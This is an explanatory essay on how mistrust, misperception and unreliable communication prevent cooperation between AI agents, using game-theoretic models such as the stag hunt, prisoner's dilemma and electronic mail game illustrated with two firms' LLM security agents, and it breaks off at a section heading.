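# How suspicion and poor communication prevent cooperation among AI agents

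## When two agents would both gain from cooperating

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its terms, cooperation breaks down when two or more parties forgo a gain open to all of them. Scholars of international relations have long used game theory to explain how states that prefer peace can end up in arms races or wars. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs that act on behalf of a person or firm. Many are LLM agents, which act on the outputs of a large language model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate although they share goals, from conflict, where they fail because their goals differ. The causes it lists include private information and the difficulty of establishing trust.

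Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, run linked computer networks, and each has put an LLM agent in charge of security. An intruder is moving back and forth between the networks. To keep the intruder out, both firms must block it on their own networks, and each agent needs the other's access records to do so. The records also show weak points that a competitor could mention to customers. Each agent must decide whether to send its records before it learns what the other has done.

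The two agents are the players in this game. A player cooperates by sending the records and defects by withholding them. A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a player's goals. Each cell in the table below gives the payoff for Alder's agent first, then the payoff for Birch's agent.

| Stag hunt | Birch's agent cooperates | Birch's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
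| **Alder's agent defects** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both agents send their records, the intruder is removed and each agent gets 1. If neither sends, each firm copes as best it can alone and each agent gets 0. If only one sends, the agent that withholds gets 0.5, because it can protect its own firm for a while and learns something about a competitor, though the intruder will return through the other network. The agent that sent its records loses 0.5, because it exposed its firm and got nothing in return.

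A game with this ranking of outcomes is called a stag hunt. Each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The game has two equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by switching alone. Both agents sending is one, since an agent that withheld instead would drop from 1 to 0.5, and both withholding is the other, since an agent that sent instead would drop from 0 to −0.5. Both agents prefer the first equilibrium, but the payoffs alone do not guarantee that they will reach it.

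Each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Say Alder's agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Birch's agent will withhold. Sending is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7 on average, and withholding is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it should send. If it thinks the chance is 60 percent, sending is worth 0.1 and withholding 0.2, so it should withhold. Its aims are the same in both cases, and it would still most prefer to exchange records.

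How much suspicion it takes to prevent cooperation depends heavily on what a lone cooperator stands to lose. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives the example of a hunter who will starve without a meal today. He is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and highly trusts his companions. In the agents' case, if a lone cooperator lost 5 instead of 0.5, a 10 percent chance of being left exposed would be enough to make withholding the better choice, with an expected payoff of 0.45 against 0.4 for cooperating.

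If the networks are separate but the case is otherwise the same, an agent that has the other firm's records can protect its own firm permanently, whatever happens to the other. It can also use the weak points it has learned about to win customers. Withholding its records while the other agent sends its own is then worth 1.5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch's agent cooperates | Birch's agent defects |
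|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Alder's agent defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after the story of two prisoners, questioned separately, who can each go free by accusing the other. Each player does better by defecting, earning 1.5 instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suspicion plays no part in this result, since Alder's agent would withhold its records even if it were certain that Birch's agent was about to send its own. According to Jervis, players in a stag hunt have only defensive reasons to defect, while players in a prisoner's dilemma also have offensive ones.

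Real agents seldom know which of the two games they are in, because they do not know each other's payoffs. Alder's agent may be sure of its own instructions, but it cannot read the instructions Birch gave its agent, let alone what that agent learned in training. Game theorists model this by giving each player a type, which the player knows and the other has to guess. A benign type has stag hunt preferences, while a hostile type prefers to defect whatever the other does. Trust, t, is the probability a player assigns to the other being benign, and mistrust, m = 1 − t, is the probability it assigns to the other being hostile.

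*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses this setup and calls the two types "normal" and "bad". When both players move at once, mutual defection between benign players is always an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, but only if mistrust is below a threshold, which is one half for the payoffs in the stag hunt table. Above that threshold, two benign agents will both withhold cooperation, and each will get 0 instead of the 1 it would get if both cooperated. Sorting players into two types is a simplification, since a firm's agent might be cooperative about security and ruthless about prices.

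### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Doubt about the other player's type is only one of the things that can prevent cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of imperfect information, which matters because the remedies differ.

Mistrust, in their informal definition, is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Sparta did not know whether the leaders of Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong the Athenian navy was. Alder's agent is in the same position if it cannot tell whether Birch's agent has orders to put customers ahead of security. The letter m covers only doubt about preferences, but doubt about capabilities can do similar damage, for instance if Alder's agent does not know how much Birch could do with a list of weak points.

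Misperception means that a player sees the other's action imperfectly. The most important case is cooperation that looks like defection, which happens with probability e. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, a junior Athenian commander or an ally of Athens acts more aggressively than the Athenian leaders wished, so Sparta draws the wrong conclusion about their intentions. Similarly, Birch's agent might send its full records, but a mail filter strips out half of them. Alder's agent receives a file with obvious gaps and concludes that Birch's agent is holding back.

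Misunderstanding means being wrong or unsure about what the other agent has seen or believes. Birch's agent does not know about the filter, so when Alder's agent withholds its own records the following week, Birch's agent cannot tell that this is a reply to a damaged file and takes it for unprovoked defection. Had it known, it could have excused the reply and sent the file again.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use Taiwan as an example involving states. Most Americans saw the visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a major escalation. When the Chinese defense minister said China would fight "to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, most Americans saw the statement as a major escalation, while China saw it as consistent with the status quo. Each government thought it was restating a known position and blamed the other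 for changing it.

In game theory, mistrust is incomplete information about a player's type, and misperception is imperfect monitoring of actions. Misunderstanding arises when the monitoring is also private, so that a player cannot tell what the other observed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that research on conflict has neglected misperception and, even more, misunderstanding. Jervis's well-known 1976 book has "misperception" in its title, but by their account it deals mostly with what they call mistrust, along with psychological error.

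### From Hobbes to the security dilemma

The idea that fear alone can produce conflict is much older than game theory. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (which then meant distrust) and glory. He argued that when no common power keeps people in check, the most reasonable way to be secure is "anticipation", which means mastering others before they become dangerous. This applies even to people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who only defend themselves will not last long against them. Hobbes thought that kings lived permanently in this condition, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors.

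Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, read this passage as describing a stag hunt with a few hostile types in it. They cite Hobbes's rule of reason, which is to seek peace where there is hope of it and otherwise to use the advantages of war. In game terms, the rule is to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. This is a fair reading of the rule, but the traditional model of Hobbes's anarchy is the prisoner's dilemma, according to *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR*, an article on the international relations website E-IR.

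The stag hunt gets its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). To catch a stag, every hunter must stay at his post. But if a hare comes within reach of one of them, he chases it and the others lose the stag. Rousseau's hunters do this because they hardly think about the future, not because they fear one another. Later writers added the fear. In Jervis's version, a hunter who prefers the stag may still leave because he suspects that another hunter has not understood the plan, cannot resist a hare, or is himself worried about someone else in the party. Voicing this suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt him.

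The term "security dilemma" dates from the early Cold War. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, applied it to groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group acquires power to protect itself from the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst in turn, and the result is a vicious circle even though no group wanted more than safety. The historian Herbert Butterfield described nearly the same thing in 1951 as "Hobbesian fear". According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome mutual suspicion, but Herz thought that adversaries could come to see each other's hostile behavior as a defensive response to their own.

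The best-known illustration of this problem comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy. A householder takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot at, and so on. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) pointed out that business partners who are each slightly tempted to run off with the joint assets face the same table of payoffs.

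Schelling (1958), *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, where the analysis first appeared, asked whether this piling up of fears could turn a small danger into a large one between two rational players. The book answers with the payoffs of the stag hunt table above: 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking alone, −0.5 for being attacked, and 0 if both attack. Schelling then supposed that each player has some fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, even after deciding not to. If that chance is 20 percent for each, holding fire is worth 0.64 on average when the other player also means to hold fire, and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither gains by attacking. If the chance is 80 percent, holding fire is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1. Attacking is then better whatever the other player decides, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

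Schelling found that either the basic danger is large enough to make both players attack, or the layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing to it. Fear does not multiply gradually between these cases. This result depends on the strong assumption that the two basic probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that both know them, and so on without end. Schelling did get a spiral when he changed how the players respond. If the householder and the burglar act out of nervousness, each one's fear makes the other more likely to fire. A calm government can produce the same effect through its warning system. The more it fears an attack, the less evidence it requires before it retaliates, and the more likely it is to attack by mistake.

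Some writers call this predicament Schelling's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström use "Hobbesian trap" as an equivalent. In later work, they tie that term to the fear that the opponent will strike first, and use "Thucydides trap" when the fear is that the opponent is becoming too powerful. Martin Wight, in *Gain, Fear and Glory*, used the phrase "Hobbesian predicament" when discussing how hard it is for former adversaries to build trust.

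"Security dilemma" is a more troublesome term because scholars disagree about which game it names. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that some use it for games like the prisoner's dilemma and others for stag hunts. For Jervis, the dilemma is that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade, whether or not Britain intended it. Jervis treated this as an additional problem that the original stag hunt lacks, and he analyzed it with both games. Scholars also disagree about how far the security dilemma reaches. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost always makes them compete.

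What helps two agents cooperate depends on which game they are in. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, convincing each agent that the other is well disposed achieves nothing, and only a change in the payoffs or an enforceable agreement will help. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough. From here on, "security dilemma" means, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky, a stag hunt between players who are unsure of each other's type. In this game, steps that one player takes for its own safety make the other less safe, and benign players may end up in conflict.

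## Mistrust: the fear of a hostile partner

The payoffs determine how suspicious a benign player can be before it stops cooperating. On a scale where each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, a player who cooperates alone gets −l, where l is above 0. A player who defects alone gets g, which is below 1 for a benign player.

| Payoffs of a benign player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
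|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −l |
| **Player defects** | g | 0 |

The partner is hostile with probability m, and a hostile partner always defects. Assume for the moment that a benign partner will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth (1 − m) × 1 + m × (−l) on average, and defecting is worth (1 − m) × g + m × 0. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

1 − m − ml ≥ g − mg,

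which rearranges to

m ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive this threshold in a slightly different form. It compares 1 − g, which a player loses by defecting against a partner who would have cooperated, with l, which it loses by cooperating with a partner who defects.

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the threshold is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, so Alder's agent should send its records if it thinks the chance that Birch's agent is hostile is at most one in three. If l rises to 4, the threshold falls to 0.5 / 4.5, or one ninth, and Alder's agent should withhold its records even if its mistrust is only 12 percent. The table below gives the highest level of mistrust at which a benign player still cooperates.

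| | l = 0.5 | l = 1 | l = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **g = 0** | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| **g = 0.5** | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| **g = 0.9** | 17% | 9% | 2% |

Both g and l are measured relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, so they shrink as that gain grows. If removing the intruder became twice as valuable and nothing else changed, g would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and l from 1 to 0.5, raising the threshold from 33 to 60 percent.

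### First-strike advantage

Scholars of war call g the first-strike advantage and l the second-strike disadvantage, even when both players move at once. Both numbers depend on military technology, geography and tactics. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, recount that Germany's plan before the First World War required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize. When Russia mobilized in July 1914, it gave assurances that the move was not directed against Germany. Germany attacked France anyway, because waiting risked a war on two fronts. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than the weapons of 1914, but they give little first-mover advantage when the victim can still strike back, as Baliga and Sjöström note.

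In the network case, g is high if Alder can profit from Birch's records for a long time before the intruder returns. The loss l is high if the weak points in a firm's own records take months to repair.

The people an agent answers to can also raise l, the loss from cooperating alone. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model, developed with David Lucca, in which some leaders lose office only if they hold back while the other country attacks. For these leaders, l includes the value of staying in office. The model predicts more conflict when a country has such a leader than when it has a dictator or a fully democratic government. A security agent would face a similar incentive if its firm replaced it whenever a competitor took advantage of it, but never for missing a chance to cooperate.

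The level of mistrust, m, often comes from history. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, who found lower trust today among Africans whose ethnic groups suffered heavily from slave raids. They also cite Dominic Rohner and colleagues, who found that exposure to ethnic fighting in Uganda in the early 2000s reduced trust and strengthened ethnic identity. Conflict can therefore create mistrust, which makes further conflict more likely. Two agents that meet for the first time have no such history, so m is little more than a guess about how agents in general behave.

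### Why trust in the partner is not enough

The threshold assumes that a benign partner will cooperate, but a player cannot be sure of that. An agent that expects even a benign partner to withhold does better to withhold too. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even if m is zero, because an agent can trust its partner's motives and still expect it to withhold.

The threshold is therefore better understood as a limit on the total chance that the partner defects, for whatever reason. Take the case where l is 4 and the limit is 11 percent. Alder's agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Birch's agent is hostile, and a 10 percent chance that it would withhold out of caution if it were benign. The total chance of defection is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5 percent. This exceeds the limit, so Alder's agent should withhold even though it is 95 percent sure that its partner is benign.

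Thucydides describes such expectations in his account of the Peloponnesian War. Envoys from Corcyra persuaded Athens to help them against Corinth, an ally of Sparta, by arguing that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Corinthian envoys meanwhile scolded the Spartans for waiting to be invaded instead of attacking first. Baliga and Sjöström point out that these expectations were rational, since the war did come. Once each side expected war, it made sense to prepare to strike, and those preparations confirmed the other side's expectations.

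### How a few hostile players can make everyone defect

So far every benign player has had the same payoffs, but in practice some are closer to being hostile than others. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that when benign players differ in this way, a very small share of hostile players can rule out all cooperation.

The players are two governments deciding at the same time whether to buy new weapons. Buying weapons counts as defecting. A government that arms loses an amount c, which may reflect money spent, other goals given up, or political trouble, and only that government knows how large its c is. If only one government arms, it gains b from its superiority and the other loses d.

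| Payoffs of a government with cost c | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Government cooperates** | 0 | −d |
| **Government defects** | b − c | −c |

If c is below b, the government is hostile, because it prefers to arm even against an unarmed neighbor. If c is between b and d, it is benign and prefers to do whatever its neighbor does.

Let c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, with b = 5 and d = 120. Five percent of governments are then hostile. A government with a cost of 8 would prefer that nobody arm, but it knows there is at least a 5 percent chance that its neighbor will. At 5 percent, staying unarmed costs it 0.05 × 120 = 6 on average, while arming costs it 8 − 0.95 × 5 = 3.25. It therefore arms, and the same reasoning applies to every government with a cost below 10.75.

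But now nearly 11 percent of governments will arm, so every government with a cost below about 17 will arm out of fear. The cutoff then climbs to 25, 34, 44, 55, 69 and 84, and at the next step it passes 100. Even a government with a cost of 99 ends up arming, although it would stay unarmed if it thought its neighbor had an 80 percent chance of arming. Universal arming is the only equilibrium, even though 95 percent of governments are benign.

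This result seems to contradict Schelling's finding that layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing to a small basic danger, but the two models assume different players. Schelling's two players had identical payoffs, so a given danger moved both of them or neither. When payoffs vary by degrees, some player is always close enough to arming that a little more fear makes it arm. The result also departs from Jervis, who thought that spirals occur partly because the people caught in them do not understand them. In this model, everyone arms because they understand the spiral perfectly.

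The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each player's cost is private and unrelated to the other's, so knowing one's own cost reveals nothing about the partner.
- Costs vary continuously, with no gaps.
- Every player would defect against a partner who was certain to defect, which means that even the highest cost is below d.
- Players close to being hostile are common enough. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition: for every cost c, the share of players with costs up to c must be at least c / d. In the example, 50 percent of governments have costs up to 50, and 50 / 120 is only 42 percent.
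- Everything except the individual costs is common knowledge.

When these assumptions hold, all players defect no matter how small b is, and therefore no matter how few players are hostile. If the multiplier condition fails and b is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players cooperate.

Fear stops spreading if it reaches a gap in governments' costs. If 5 percent of governments were hostile and all the others had costs above 50, the first step would alarm only governments with costs below 10.75, and none of the non-hostile governments would have costs that low. Models with only two types have the widest possible gap. Baliga and Sjöström make this point about a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which benign states have no reason to arm if hostile states are rare enough.

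Players who would never defect also limit the spiral. If d were 80 instead of 120, governments with costs above 80 would stay unarmed even against an armed neighbor. By the formula in *The Hobbesian Trap*, the spiral would then end with 20 percent of governments arming, still four times the share that are hostile.

The fear also has to be mutual. If everyone knew that one government had a cost of, say, 30, there would be an equilibrium in which it and every benign neighbor stayed unarmed. Benign neighbors would have nothing to fear from the government, and it would face only the 5 percent risk of meeting a hostile neighbor, which it could tolerate.

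In some conflicts, fear makes players back down instead. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, study two players who can each try to seize part of a disputed territory. If a clash would be very damaging, a player who expects the other to push ahead does better by giving way, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In such conflicts, players push ahead because they don't fear that the other will. In their model, fear leads to aggression when a clash does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage.

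Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel also model conflict driven by fear, but they start from small differences in how the two players see the same situation.

Baliga and Sjöström's result is a theorem, and it is unclear how closely real players follow it. The government with a cost of 99 arms only after working through nine steps of reasoning and assuming that its neighbor has worked through eight. If all governments stopped after two steps, about 17 percent would arm. That is still more than three times the share that are hostile, but most pairs would remain at peace.

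### Must a careful player assume the worst?

Realists, who explain conflict between states by the lack of any authority above them, have argued about this for decades. Offensive and defensive realists share most of their premises. Both assume that every state can harm others to some degree, that none can be certain of the others' intentions, and that states act rationally and want above all to survive. Offensive realists conclude that great powers must gain as much power over their rivals as they can. Defensive realists think restraint is often safer, because expansion provokes resistance.

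John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, restated this position in a 2026 article. "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete," he writes, according to a summary in India's World, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*. The premise about intentions carries much of the weight, and Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends it in detail. A policy brief based on that article, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, sets out the steps:

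- Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them.
- A state's domestic character is a poor guide. Historians with full access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. A state that only wants security may also decide that the way to get it is to eliminate a rival.
- Behavior is not much better as a guide. States rarely make deep cuts in their arms, and delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were defensive.
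- States have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may pose as peaceful to lull its victims, while a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter attack.
- Intentions can change. Even a correct reading of today's leaders says little about their successors.

Rosato concludes that if China's rise continues, intense competition with the United States is virtually inevitable.

In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) reply that defensive realists can accept much of what Rosato says about uncertainty and still reject the conclusion. A small probability of hostility, they argue, does not justify acting as if hostility were certain. In the one-shot game, Rosato's premises imply that m is never zero, but defection requires m to be above the threshold. If g is 0.5, l is 1, m is 10 percent and a benign partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.8 on average. Defecting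 is worth 0.45, so a player who always assumes the worst gives up almost half of what it could expect to gain.

An offensive realist can answer that l is much larger than 1 when the loss is national survival, which may be worth more than any possible gain. With g at 0.5, a 1 percent chance of hostility is enough to prevent cooperation once l exceeds 49.5, and if l has no limit, any doubt is enough. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that the whole theory rests on this hidden assumption that survival is an absolute goal. Defensive realists reply that states are much harder to kill than people. A major power can usually survive a first blow, so it can wait for better evidence of an attack. On this view, l has to be estimated case by case, and it will be far larger for a small country without natural barriers than for one protected by an ocean.

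Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the two schools have much in common. They read the "tragedy" in the title of Mearsheimer's main book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, as the fact that competition forces conflict even on states that would prefer peace. Offensive realism could also rest on a high g, though they do not read Mearsheimer this way. If dominating a peaceful neighbor makes a state safer than living beside it, then g is above 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. States would then compete, but not because of mistrust.

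The contagion argument gives offensive realists some support that Rosato's premises do not. The defensive realists' reply works if benign states cooperate when hostile ones are rare, as they can in a model with two types. But if states range by small degrees from peaceful to hostile, and the other assumptions hold, a 1 percent share of hostile states can lead every state to arm. To settle the dispute, both sides would need to know more than that intentions are uncertain. They would need to know how many states are close to arming and how far each state believes the others have followed the same reasoning.

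The two schools also differ over how many conflicts are tragic, meaning that both parties were benign. Kydd argued that such conflicts are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. To see how information could have this effect, suppose that 40 percent of players are hostile, with g = 0.5 and l = 1, and that any defection counts as a conflict. Mistrust is above the threshold of one third, so everyone defects, and 36 percent of conflicts are between two benign players. Now suppose that each player gets a report on its partner's type that is right 90 percent of the time, and that benign players cooperate when the report is favorable. Two benign players will usually cooperate, while every pair with a hostile member still ends in conflict, so only about 10 percent of conflicts are between benign players. With reports that are right 99 percent of the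 time, the figure is about 1 percent. Kydd's claim concerns a game played once, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that it need not hold when the game is repeated.

Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, applies this view to the Cold War. He argues that most of the mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy, whereas many people saw the conflict as a tragedy in which both sides were willing to compromise but could not trust each other. He also thinks that trustworthy states can reassure each other even when mistrust is strong. The Cold War does not fit his theory perfectly, because in his model stronger states are more likely to be expansionist, and the United States was the stronger of the two in 1945.

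In a later book, Rosato argues that great powers mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage even in relationships that others have described as trusting, including those between Bismarck's Germany and Russia and between the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. If he is right, mistrust among great powers is very common. But this does not show that their mistrust was strong enough to prevent cooperation, since a state can doubt its partner, seek advantage and still find cooperation on a particular matter worth the risk.

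## Lost messages and the lack of common knowledge

Even players who trust each other's motives need to know that the other will act. Computer scientists ran into this problem when trying to make separate machines act together over unreliable connections. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes its best-known form, the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978.

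Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. In this game, attacking is cooperation and staying in camp is defection.

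Suppose that the messenger happens to get through every time.

1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. B would stay in camp if the message had not arrived, so A will not attack yet.
2. B sends a confirmation, and it arrives. A now knows that B knows the plan. But B cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it, so B will not attack either.
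3. A confirms the confirmation. That settles B's doubt, but now A cannot tell whether this third message arrived, and B will not attack without it.

More messages only move the doubt from one general to the other, and no number of them is enough. Suppose that some plan works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. Whoever sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message does not arrive. The plan would therefore work with one message fewer, so the smallest number can only be zero. But with zero messages, B never hears of the attack, so the plan cannot work.

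The generals lack common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if a plan rules out attacking alone, the generals can attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", while common knowledge requires every level. When messages may fail to arrive, exchanging them cannot create common knowledge that would not have existed anyway. The only plan that rules out a lone attack is one under which neither general ever attacks.

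No finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for the generals, but other problems need only a few. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and said yes. The second time, both say yes. They could not have worked this out without the announcement, because neither knew that the other knew that someone was muddy. Two levels of knowledge are enough to solve the puzzle for two muddy children, and ten levels are enough for ten.

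Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second to arrive and has no timestamp. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell how long the message took, so it must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further round of "knows that the other knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the players never reach it. A shared clock and a timestamp on the message would solve the problem.

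Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that, taken literally, this means people on a video call never gain common knowledge of anything said on it. They propose a definition tied to events instead of moments, in which the sender knows when sending that the receiver will know when receiving, and so on. By this definition, even a carrier pigeon can create common knowledge if it always arrives, but the definition does not help generals whose messenger may be caught.

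### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but most players would accept a small risk. Halpern and Moses note that if messages usually arrive, it is easy to design a plan in which one general is very likely to attack when the other does. However, in *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) found that cooperation can still break down between players who only weigh probabilities.

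His game can be adapted to the two security agents with the payoffs from Lederman's *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017). The intruder is exposed on half of all days, and the firms can then expel it by shutting down both networks for an hour. On the other days it is hidden, and a shutdown achieves nothing. An agent cooperates by shutting down its network and defects by keeping it online.

| Intruder exposed | Birch's agent cooperates | Birch's agent defects |
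|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Alder's agent defects** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

When the intruder is hidden, an agent gets −2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other does.

Only Alder's agent can see whether the intruder is exposed. If the intruder is exposed, Alder's mail program automatically sends Birch a message. Birch's program confirms it, Alder's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each agent then sees how many messages its own program has sent and makes its choice.

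On days when the intruder is exposed, the programs send ten messages on average. Yet if it is common knowledge that both agents are rational, neither will ever shut down its network. An agent should cooperate only if the chance that the other defects is at most one third, according to the mistrust threshold formula with g = 0 and l = 2.

- **Alder's agent has sent nothing.** The intruder is hidden, so it defects.
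- **Birch's agent has received nothing.** Either the intruder is hidden, which happens on 50 percent of days, or it is exposed and the first message got lost, which happens on 5 percent. The chance that it is hidden is therefore 91 percent, and Birch's agent defects.
- **Alder's agent has sent one message and received no reply.** Either the message got lost, with a probability of 10 percent, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. The chance that Birch's agent has received nothing and will defect is 10 / 19, or 53 percent. Alder's agent defects, although it knows that the intruder is exposed.
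- **Birch's agent has received one message, but no answer to its confirmation.** There is again a 53 percent chance that its own message got lost. In that case Alder's agent has had no reply and will defect, so Birch's agent defects too.

The same step works for any number of messages. An unanswered message is always more likely to have got lost than the reply to it, because there can be no reply unless the message arrives. More reliable mail would not help. Even if only one message in a thousand got lost, the chance that the message was lost rather than the reply would still be just over 50 percent. A smaller loss from cooperating alone would help. If that loss were less than 0.9, Alder's agent could expect to gain by cooperating after one unanswered message.

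Rubinstein himself found the result hard to believe, but it still holds when some details of the story change. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) extends it to more realistic timing and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

### Approximate common knowledge

The agents would do better without the confirmations. Suppose Alder's program sends a single message and Birch's never replies. Alder's agent is then 90 percent sure the message arrived. If Birch's agent shuts down whenever it gets the message, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 to Alder's agent, which is better than 0. This is an equilibrium, and the agents expel the intruder on 90 percent of the days when it is exposed.

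Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, use this comparison to show why it matters whether the sender expects a reply. If Alder's agent expects a reply and gets none, its confidence that the message arrived falls from 90 to 47 percent, but if it expects no reply, its confidence stays at 90 percent.

The idea behind their analysis comes from Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. Common p-belief resembles common knowledge, but replaces certainty with a minimum level of confidence, p. Each player must be at least that confident of the fact, at least that confident that the other players are too, and so on without end. With the payoffs above, the agents can cooperate if it is common two-thirds-belief that the intruder is exposed. A single message, once it arrives, makes this common 90-percent-belief. The automatic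 confirmations can produce many levels of certainty, but they never produce even common one-half-belief.

This approach keeps the standard assumption that players are fully rational and know this about each other, but Alder's agent must accept that it will sometimes shut down alone. Someone must also choose a suitable channel in advance, which is often impossible. Morris and Shin note that in many economic settings, people have to act on whatever information they happen to have.

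It also matters whether the agents have the same interests. If both reliably followed a rule that maximized their joint payoff, they could cooperate after one delivered message, even with the confirmations running. But Alder's agent, having heard nothing back, would rather break the rule. A firm that owned both agents could build them to follow it. Sharing the losses would also help. If both agents lost 2 in a failed attempt, instead of only the one that shut down, each would need 40 percent confidence that the other would cooperate. If the intruder were then exposed on 95 percent of days, Morris and Shin's formula implies an equilibrium in which both cooperate on at least 85 percent of days, whatever the channel.

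Approximate common knowledge is not enough when players have a continuous range of choices. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two friends want to meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but above all they want to end up in the same place. The host can see the weather, while the visitor has a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time. If the visitor follows the forecast, the host should stand a tenth of the way from the bar to the restaurant in dry weather, in case the visitor has gone to the restaurant. When the forecast is dry, the visitor should then stand 18 percent of the way along, and so on. The adjustments stop only when both go to the same spot in all weather, which makes the forecast useless. This happens with any imperfect forecast. Two agents that each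 try to match how much data the other shares could face the same difficulty.

### Limited reasoning and doubts about rationality

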